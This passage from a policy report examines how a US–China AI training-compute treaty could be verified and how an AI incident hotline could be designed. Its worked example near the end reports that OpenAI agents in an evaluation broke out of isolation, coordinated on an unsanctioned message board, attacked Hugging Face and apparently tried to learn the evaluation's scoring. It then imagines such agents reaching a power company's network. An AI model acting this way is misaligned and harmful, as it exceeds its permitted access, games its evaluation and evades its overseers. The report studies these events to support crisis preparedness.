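The value of training also depends on whether the field lacks applicants or jobs. Federal agencies told USCET that they struggle to recruit people who know China. Chen (2026), in *Fewer opportunities, less passion, no clue?*, points to a lack of career paths for American China specialists, and 80,000 Hours is unsure how many full-time China posts the long-term research groups can support. Agencies could be short of people who can get a clearance while think tanks are short of money for salaries. Training would help with a lack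 of applicants, but if the bottleneck is jobs, it would mostly produce graduates who can't find work in the field. Employers could clear up much of this by publishing how many qualified people apply for each post.

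## Checking whether an AI agreement is being kept

The commitments of September 2026 need almost no verification, because neither government promised to limit anything. A limit on AI training would need more, since a government that respected the limit while its rival secretly ignored it could end up worse off than with no agreement. Before signing, each government would want to know how likely it was to catch cheating.

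A researcher can judge a proposed agreement in six steps: state the rule, choose a compute threshold, list the ways to break the rule, match evidence to each, estimate the chance of detection, and weigh what inspection reveals against what it protects. The steps affect one another. For example, a lower threshold covers more models but makes cheating harder to detect.

### Stating the rule

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement that makes a useful test case. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on covered chips, and they would ban any such run unless its operator had declared it and accepted monitoring. Both countries could keep building more capable models, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

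This rule refers to things that a monitor can count, whereas a ban on "dangerous models" would first require the two governments to agree on what makes a model dangerous. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an online forum post, argues that the rules Washington and Beijing negotiate will depend largely on which ones they can verify. One of its examples is a requirement that AI systems pass standard evaluations before anyone uses them, even inside the company that built them.

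Even a rule that is easy to check may fail to achieve its purpose. For example, a developer could prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10^25 operations, but the model could still be unsafe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on checking compliance with technical rules and leaves the question of whether those rules achieve their purpose to separate research.

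Definitions would probably take up much of the negotiation. If a company trains a model in March and trains it further in July, the treaty has to specify whether the two jobs count as one training run. It also has to specify whether it covers chips in military data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that governments may refuse to let anyone track those chips. But exempting them would let each side legally do in military data centres what the treaty bans elsewhere.

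### Choosing a compute threshold

The threshold determines how many chips a violator needs and for how long:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed in use)

Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and training uses 40% of that. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 10,000 chips about 289 days. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 chips can finish in about 29 days. The table extends the calculation to other sizes. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one H100, and assumes each uses about one kilowatt.

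| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 289 days |

Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 could take anywhere from about 14 months to a little over four years. A treaty would therefore need a procedure for lowering its threshold, and the negotiators would not know how often it would have to be used.

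*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development. Four of them set a threshold above which training would be illegal, but the thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The other four focus on verification methods and do not set a threshold.

The strictest of the eight comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers think that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing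 models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. By the formula above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so at first the limit makes the ban hard to evade. But they would need only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so the limit does much less to enforce the approval requirement. If training became three times more efficient each year, after two years 16 chips could match today's 10^24-FLOP run in under seven months. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on AI algorithms.

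Compute thresholds also miss the capability some models gain by reasoning longer about a problem. Lowering the threshold doesn't fix this, because there is no new training run to declare. Daley considers monitoring training compute defensible in the near term, but only as a warning sign.

### Matching evidence to violations

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. They divide the task into three problems: keeping monitored sites compliant, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding hidden capacity. The table applies these three problems to Daley's rule.

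| How a party could break or avoid the rule | Sub-problem | Evidence that might show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run a larger job than it declared | Monitored sites | Inspection, rerunning of the training, measurements on or near the chips |
| Pass off training as ordinary customer service | Monitored sites | Network records, replay of the model's answers |
| Send new chips to an undeclared site | New chips | Factory records, chip registry |
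| Train at an undeclared site | Hidden capacity | Satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers, intelligence |
| Split one run among many small sites | Hidden capacity | Internet traffic, intelligence |
| Reach the same ability with less compute | None | None, because the run is legal |

Evidence can also be sorted by how much cooperation it requires. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods that work with little or no access, such as satellites, methods that need the suspected country's permission, and methods that depend on rules for hardware. The distinction matters for two rivals because a country can withdraw its permission in a crisis, when the other side would most want to know what it was doing.

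### Keeping monitored sites compliant

The simplest evidence comes from developers' own reports. The European Union, the United States and China have some reporting requirements, but *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight.

Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspection, the most familiar kind of oversight. Inspectors would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration, and install cameras to show whether anyone moves or adds hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this usable immediately. But an inspector can learn almost nothing about what a server is computing by looking at it. Counting chips only sets an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done, so other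 methods are needed to find out what it ran.

Cheaper checks exist for ordinary commercial sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections, audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers, and comparisons between a buyer's declared use of chips and its line of business. Such a comparison would flag a furniture maker with 5,000 advanced chips, for example. The paper proposes these checks to enforce export controls and suggests that they could also serve as a trial for future AI agreements.

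Rerunning parts of the declared training gives much stronger evidence. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training, along with the code and data used between each snapshot and the next. A verifier picks some of these stretches at random, repeats the training from the earlier snapshot, and checks that the result matches the later snapshot.

Suppose a training run is divided into 10,000 stretches and the developer has falsified 1% of them. Rerunning 300 at random will catch at least one false stretch about 95% of the time. That is only 3% of the work, but for a run of 10^26 FLOP it is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 1,000 chips nearly three months. The verifier therefore needs its own substantial AI cluster, and both governments have to be sure that nobody can use it to steal the model. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data designed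 to pass a partial rerun.

A successful rerun shows that the declared training took place, but not that the site did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, a verifier can add up the declared jobs and compare the total with an estimate of how much computation the chips did, based on power use and other measurements. This works better with a high compute threshold. A site with 10,000 chips does about 10^26 FLOP in 289 days. If the estimate is off by 10%, 10^25 FLOP could go unexplained, which is a small part of a 10^26 run but enough for ten runs of 10^24.

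Chips could also keep records of their own work. Some already have security features that check which software is running or protect data during a computation, and Baker and colleagues think features like these could eventually give the smallest margin of error. But Chinese and American officials would each have to trust records from chips designed in the other country. Many older chips might also need replacing.

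Devices outside the chips avoid part of this problem. Network taps copy the data passing between chips, and sensors measure physical signs of activity such as power use. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods.

Testing has started, but on a small scale. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation of a model's outputs on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a testbed with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo builds these tools and so has an interest in the field's success, but the field does need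 hostile tests with published failures.

If none of these measurements satisfies the other side, the operator can turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the power is off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the reliable last resort, which is why they consider monitored sites a manageable problem. Turning the chips off would be very expensive, because they could no longer serve customers.

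### Recording a cluster's traffic without trusted processors

Network taps raise an awkward question about who builds them. An American device in a Chinese data centre might copy secrets, and a Chinese device might fail to record violations. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design in which neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. It works as follows:

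1. All data entering or leaving the cluster passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of the messages that could carry hidden information and sends them out on a fixed schedule. Where it needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and a formula combines the two. Neither side can control the result.
3. The gateway computes a hash of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and the original can't in practice be worked out from it.
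4. Only the hashes go to the verifier. An optical splitter, which simply divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. Other splitters let the verifier watch the parts that the operator controls.
5. The operator stores the original data. The verifier later selects some hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which replays the computations without showing the verifier the contents.

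The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks find a false one about 96% of the time, however much traffic the cluster handles.

The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a secret job out of the cluster, but it doesn't prevent the job from running. Even then, it works only if inspectors are sure that the building has no other connection. AI models also give slightly different outputs when the same computation runs on different hardware, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, and an operator could hide information in them. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculate, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak one terabyte, about the size of the largest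 open models, in under three days.

Exactly repeatable computation would close most of this gap. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek published software for it in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed. Nobody has yet demonstrated the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months, which is little work compared with almost anything else in arms control.

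### Tracking new chips

A chip registry records each AI chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory through testing, packaging and installation. Every transfer needs a new entry, and inspectors can check a sample of entries against the hardware.

A chip registry is feasible because few companies make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips. Governments could monitor these suppliers or, in the worst case, stop production. A falling threshold weakens a registry only slightly, because the registry tracks chips individually. Secret factories could eventually become a problem, but they would be larger and easier to find than the clusters they supplied.

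The paper's conclusion that this sub-problem is solvable today has a large exception, because it doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A Chinese registry of chips from Chinese factories would reassure Washington only if outsiders could inspect the factories, and Beijing would likewise need outsiders to be able to inspect American cloud companies. Remote location checks could help, but Scher and Thiergart think these need more secure chips.

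A registry that starts in 2027 would also miss the chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips matter even though newer ones will soon make up most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since each government would assume that the other had left some chips out.

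### Finding hidden capacity

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has made the best public attempt to find out where the world's AI chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch located sites holding 15% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming their owners.

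Epoch AI only looked for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the 15% isn't a detection rate. Intelligence agencies can surely do better. The ownership figure is less reassuring than it looks, because knowing which company owns a chip doesn't show which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, after further tracing, about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. One per cent of those would be enough for the 289-day run in the example above.

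Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The main clue is cooling equipment. A 10 MW site can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or chillers that would normally serve a much larger one. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the whole data centre fits into a 12-metre container.

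The 10 MW figure comes from a single open analysis that used software to classify satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and a government with better cameras and more analysts may be able to see the smaller sites, so the true limit could be lower.

Electricity records have a similar problem. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, according to a 2023 estimate that probably misses some in China. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, but millions of ordinary businesses have loads of that size. An investigator also needs the electricity company's cooperation, which a hostile government could block.

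These limits all assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Deliberate concealment weakens every signal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

People may be the better source here. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues count them as three of the six layers of verification that states could build. Their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, a project with 200 staff would have about an 87% chance of being exposed, and one with 20 staff only 18%. The 1% is invented, and the chance of reporting would be lower in a country that punishes leaks severely. The comparison still shows why smaller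 projects are harder to catch this way too.

### Estimating the chance of detection

Suppose intelligence agencies have a list of N suspicious sites, k of them really contain hidden clusters, and the treaty allows n inspections. If inspectors choose at random, their chance of visiting at least one hidden cluster is:

P = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the chance that every inspection goes to an innocent site. With 200 candidate sites and 20 inspections, inspectors find a single hidden site 10% of the time. With five hidden sites, they find at least one about 41% of the time.

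Better intelligence can raise the chance of finding a hidden site more than extra inspections can. Doubling the inspections to 40 raises the chance of finding a single hidden site from 10% to 20%. Cutting the list from 200 sites to 40, while keeping 20 inspections, raises it from 10% to 50%. The formula assumes that the hidden site is on the list and that inspectors will recognise it when they visit, so real chances would be lower.

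It also doesn't account for time. If the 20 inspections are spread evenly over a year, only one or two fall within a 29-day training run, and the chance of visiting the right site during the run is about 0.8%. Inspectors might still find the chips afterwards, but by then the model exists. Barnett points out that a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train, and that a government may have no way to prove it has deleted every copy. Daley concludes that detecting a run only after someone has copied the model provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

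Several methods together are more likely to detect a violation than one alone. If inspections have a 10% chance of detecting it, satellites 30% and whistleblowers 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. This calculation assumes that the methods fail independently, but a state that took great care to hide a cluster would probably defeat several of them together.

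Whether a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating depends on what happens to a government that gets caught. If G is its gain from undetected cheating and L is its loss from getting caught, it has a reason to comply when the chance of detection is greater than G / (G + L). That threshold is 10% when the loss is nine times the gain and 50% when the two are equal. If leaders believe that a secret lead in AI would be decisive, G is enormous and even very good verification may not deter them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response to a violation for later research.

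### What inspection reveals

Evidence of compliance is often useful to spies too. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is rare. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so the two Cold War powers could count them without going inside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and to find out which, an inspector has to get close enough to see trade secrets. AI clusters are somewhere in between. They are easy to recognise, but the same chips may serve customers one day and the military the next.

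A researcher can go through the evidence item by item:

| Evidence | What it shows about the rule | What else it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip counts | The most compute a site could have used | How much computing power the country could mobilise |
| Power readings | Whether activity matches the declared jobs | The timing of experiments and breakdowns |
| Snapshots, code and data | Whether the declared run took place | The model itself and how the company built it |
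| Hashes of network traffic | Whether anyone has altered the records | How much traffic there was, and little else |

Some experts in both countries think cryptography can largely solve this problem. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove the result without showing the data. The United States and China could use them to check compliance without revealing their secrets. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writing that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without exposing a model's weights or training data.

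Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a single check reveals. But he worries about what an adversary could learn by combining many checks with satellite images, hiring records and publications, perhaps years later and with better AI. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic critics of the treaty then use that doubt to demand more access, so better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach. Daley proposes testing in advance how much each method leaks, including after repeated use, and letting the inspected side check what the monitors collected and kept. He admits that this would only slow the cycle.

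### Whether verification is good enough for a treaty

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think verification is almost impossible against an adversary. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no difference. They argue that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are all unsuited to inspections or limits. They also expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, while American law would hold American companies to it. (A footnote discloses that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the article's middle section, on the current state of AI, which includes the passage on verification.)

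Dodge and Hochberg's argument is strong against a treaty on how people use AI but much weaker against a limit on large training runs. These runs need thousands of chips and megawatts of power for weeks or months, and inspectors can count chips and measure power. Expecting China to cheat is a reason to demand verification, and rules out only an agreement that relies on each government's word. Their other objection, that limits would help China catch up, is about whether a treaty serves American interests, so even perfect verification would not resolve it.

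*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and that checking compliance with rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The effort so far has been modest, and more than a year later the pilots that Amodo describes still cover racks of servers rather than whole data centres. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper by Chinese and Western scholars, is also cautious, finding that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

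Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but this is hard to reconcile with the evidence that computing capacity can be hidden. Their ban on training starts at 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips can reach in 29 days at a site too small for satellites to find reliably. They would address this by combining many sources of intelligence to locate existing chips, and by restricting research so that training doesn't become more efficient. But governments would then also have to verify what thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are working on, mostly through interviews, whistleblowers and spying, which is probably harder than counting chips.

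A more modest agreement would be easier to verify. If the two governments only had to declare training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a violator would need 10,000 chips for most of a year, or more chips for less time. A data center that large would be visible to satellites unless someone hid it, and the run would last long enough for other evidence to turn up. Verification could plausibly be good enough within a few years. It would then get worse as training became more efficient, so the agreement would have to include dates for reviewing the threshold.

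How much verification is good enough is partly a political judgment. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. If there had been 50 ambiguous events a year, three random inspections would have had a 6% chance of finding a single secret test, and seven would have had a 14% chance, neither of which is obviously adequate. According to Daley, the number of inspections each government proposed reflected how much doubt it was willing to accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

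## Designing a channel for AI incidents

An incident channel needs little verification, so the main difficulty is getting a useful message within hours, at any time of day, to someone with the authority to act on it. The two governments promised such a channel in September 2026, but by early December they had published almost nothing about how it would work.

### What is public so far

Each government's text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, has one sentence on the channel and doesn't define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of notice each side would give the other.

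Bessent has described the channel's purpose in two ways that don't quite match. On 20 September he proposed a system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In his 10 November speech, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), each nation was to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models. Only the September version would cover an attack by criminals in a third country who used a model of unknown origin. The November version is easier to apply, because a government knows more about its own companies than about what its rival considers a security threat.

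A week after that speech, the threshold was still unstated, as were the staffing and follow-up. EconoTimes cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That position probably rules out a joint centre with its own staff and leaves two national offices that exchange messages in an agreed format.

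The militaries' planned memorandum on crisis communication, which would presumably cover drones and warships, was also unfinished in mid-November. Disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks, according to the Russian magazine *Profil*, which cited the South China Morning Post.

### The record of earlier lines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important message between Moscow and Washington could take half a day to send, decode and translate. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and opened it that August. They chose teleprinters over telephones because written text gave leaders time to think and translators time to work. Each side wrote in its own language. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup, and operators tested it every hour.

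The hotline's first serious use came in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American carrier aircraft took off towards it. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin why the aircraft were in the air, so that Soviet forces nearby would not mistake them for a strike. An AI alert would serve a similar purpose by explaining an alarming event before the other side reaches its own conclusion.

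The equipment did sometimes fail. A bulldozer driver in Denmark and a farmer in Finland each cut the cable by accident, and the two governments later added satellite links. None of these breaks is known to have made a crisis worse.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are probably a better model for AI incidents. Washington and Moscow opened them in 1988 to exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, between offices staffed around the clock. In 2013 they agreed to use the same link for cyber incidents. The Obama administration reportedly used it that way in October 2016, to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. That message was a threat, so it is weak evidence of how well the link would work in an accident.

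US–China lines have a worse record, but not because of bad equipment:

| Episode | Lines available | What happened | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2001: a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | Embassies and a presidential telephone line, but no direct defence line | The US ambassador waits about 12 hours for a first meeting | Authority, then political choice |
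| October 2020 and January 2021: Beijing fears an American attack | Defence lines | The top US general calls his Chinese counterpart to reassure him | No failure |
| August 2022: the Speaker of the US House visits Taiwan | Defence lines and regular talks | Beijing cancels three sets of military talks and reportedly leaves calls unanswered | Political choice |
| February 2023: a US fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | Defence lines | Beijing refuses a call from the US defence secretary | Political choice |

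The 2001 case is the least clear. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The lack of a defence telephone line may have caused some delay, but embassy telephones worked. The usual explanation is that Chinese officials who could have answered had no authority to speak until their leaders had settled on a position. Those leaders also depended on local commanders for information about the collision. After the first day the delay was mostly political, because Beijing wanted an apology before it released the crew.

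In 2022 and 2023 Beijing refused contact to make a point, so a second cable or better encryption would not have helped. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call about the balloon. The two countries' top generals did not speak again until December 2023, after the Woodside summit.

The calls of 2020 and 2021 are an exception. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told General Li Zuocheng that the United States was not about to attack. Beijing had good reason to answer, because the calls gave it information it badly wanted. In 2001 and 2023, however, Washington wanted something from Beijing. An AI alert from the country whose model caused the incident is closer to Milley's calls.

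### The design choices

Negotiators must first decide which incidents require a message. A rule based on harm, such as deaths or a power cut, would produce few alerts and be easy to explain to leaders, but the harm may come long after the intrusion. A rule based on behaviour, such as an AI agent entering a foreign computer without permission, would produce earlier alerts, but many more of them. A third rule could cover any event that the other government might mistake for a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of unexplained nuclear incidents that could create a risk of war. This third rule best fits the channel's purpose, but officials would have to guess how their rivals would interpret an event.

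Under any notification rule, the two sides may disagree about whether an event qualifies. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that such disputes can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. A rule can avoid most of this problem by letting the sender alone decide whether an event calls for a warning.

Choosing the sender and recipient is harder because every candidate has a weakness. Presidents have authority but should not have to handle minor incidents such as a stolen password. Trade officials built the channel, and Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry expected follow-up work to continue under the trade consultations. But trade offices have no overnight staff who understand computer intrusions. Military officers are on duty overnight, but Beijing has repeatedly cut military contacts in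 protest over unrelated disputes. Technical agencies can interpret the evidence but can't promise that their governments will hold back. The most workable arrangement is probably a technical desk on each side, staffed day and night, with a named political official on call.

The message can be free text or a fixed form. Free text suits unusual events, and experienced diplomats will want control over every word. A form is quicker to translate, makes missing information obvious, and lets an official send a first alert without writing a diplomatic note. A short form with one free-text field keeps most of the benefits of both. Experts cited in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for agreed protocols of this sort on cybersecurity and crisis management, even with the mistrust between the two countries.

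Authentication matters more than it did in 1963, because software can now imitate an official's voice. The original hotline used commercially available cipher machines, so neither side had to reveal its own technology, and each side delivered its secret keys to the other through its embassy. The same approach would work for digital signatures. A signature is a code attached to a message. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the code, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. It proves who sent the message but not that the message is true. The terminals should also stay off the internet, since the incident may involve a model breaking into networks.

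The channel should have separate deadlines for acknowledging a message and answering it. A duty officer can confirm within 15 minutes that someone has read the message, without asking anyone's permission. A substantive answer requires facts, which can be slow to reach senior leaders, as the 2001 case shows. If officials must give a full answer within an hour, they may send a wrong one and then defend it. A deadline of about 12 hours for a first substantive reply would be more realistic.

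Secrecy can cover the existence of an alert as well as its contents. A government is more willing to report an embarrassing accident if the report stays private. But if every alert stays secret forever, legislators and the public can't tell whether anyone uses the channel. The governments could publish the number of alerts each year and keep the contents secret. They would also need a rule on how recipients may use the details, because a recipient could pass them to its own hackers, companies or the press. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

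Rehearsal is inexpensive and easy to neglect. Automatic test messages check the equipment, but only an exercise with people shows whether a duty officer can reach the political official on call during a national holiday. Surprise drills give the most accurate results, but they are risky between rivals because someone may mistake a drill for a real alert. The word "exercise" therefore has to be part of the signed form. Academics could run the first few exercises as Track 2 events with retired officials and publish what went wrong.

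### The offices behind the line

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a government preparing for an escaped model has to know who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom to consult, and what legal powers it could use to stop the model. A government that receives an alert from abroad has to answer the same questions in less time.

China has the clearer structure on paper. Its Emergency Response Law divides an emergency into four phases, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. For AI they would work roughly as follows:

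1. Prevention and preparedness: developers assess their models and write response plans.
2. Monitoring and early warning: they watch inputs and outputs for signs of an incident.
3. Response and rescue: they contain the damage, with government help if it is serious.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: they restore service and review what went wrong.

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for mass monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Chinese negotiators reportedly wanted to discuss a shared grading of risks, and they could propose this scale for it.

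The Chinese structure has gaps too. Zhang and colleagues find that existing rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during development are underdeveloped. The guidelines are also written for companies that provide generative AI services, so they may not cover a model's escape from a private test, the kind of event the channel is largely meant for.

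The United States has no single equivalent. A 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents made the FBI responsible for investigating attackers and the Department of Homeland Security for helping victims, with the intelligence agencies in support. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and works with their developers. A serious AI accident could involve all of them, and if Beijing sent a message at night, one of them would have to take charge.

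In the US, AI developers' duties to report incidents come mainly from state law. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and within 15 days otherwise. New York allows 72 hours. These reports go to state authorities, which do not conduct foreign policy, so the federal government would need an agreement with the states or a federal rule to get them in time.

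Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. A similar statement about wrongdoing is worth including in the US–China form because it would make an early alert less damaging to the sender.

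### A worked example based on the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot.

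Suppose that a similar test went wrong and the agents reached a model-sharing platform in Shanghai. All the times below are invented:

- Hour 0: the agents enter the platform from rented servers.
- Hour 6: the platform's engineers notice and tell the Chinese authorities.
- Hour 9: the American developer sees strange traffic leaving its test and calls the US desk.
- Hour 12: the developer stops the agents.
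- Hour 30: the developer learns that some agents had moved from the platform into a power company's office network.

Under a low threshold, the United States sends an alert as soon as it has a credible sign that an American AI system has entered a Chinese computer without permission. Under a high threshold, it waits until it has confirmed a threat to life or an intrusion into critical infrastructure. If the desk needs two hours to prepare the form, the alert goes out at hour 11 under the low threshold and hour 32 under the high one.

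| Field | Low threshold, hour 11 | High threshold, hour 32 | What it could give away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of message | Preliminary; not an exercise | Confirmed; not an exercise | Nothing |
| Event | AI agents from a private test may have entered a network in Shanghai | AI agents entered a model-sharing platform and a power company's office network | That the developer has agents able to do this |
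| Current state | Still running; the developer is trying to stop them | Stopped at hour 12; no copies found elsewhere | How well the developer can track its agents |
| Government role | None known | None found | Whether an agency took part in the test |
| Addresses and times | 40 rented servers | 212 rented servers, with start and stop times | The developer's cloud suppliers |
| Method of entry | Unknown | A stolen password and a software flaw; details after repair | A flaw that others could exploit |
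| Request | Block these addresses, keep the logs, call back | Check the power network, share relevant logs | What the sender doesn't know |
| Next update | Within 6 hours | Within 24 hours | Nothing |

The early alert contains little, but it is more useful than the late one. At hour 11, Chinese officials have known about the intrusion for five hours and can still block the addresses. By hour 32, they have spent 26 hours guessing who was behind it and may already have decided. Most of the late alert describes activity that has already ended, because the agents stopped at hour 12.

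The low threshold produces far more false alarms. In another invented example, five of 1,000 suspicious events a year are serious. A low threshold that catches all five and a fifth of the harmless events produces 204 alerts, or about four a week, and only 2.5% of them are for serious events. A high threshold that catches three of the five and 0.5% of the harmless events produces eight alerts, about 38% of them for serious events. When serious events are rare, any low threshold will produce mostly false alarms. After a few months of four alerts a week, a duty officer might well stop waking anyone up for them.

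Delay comes almost entirely from people:

total delay = time to notice + time to tell the government + time to approve the message + transmission time

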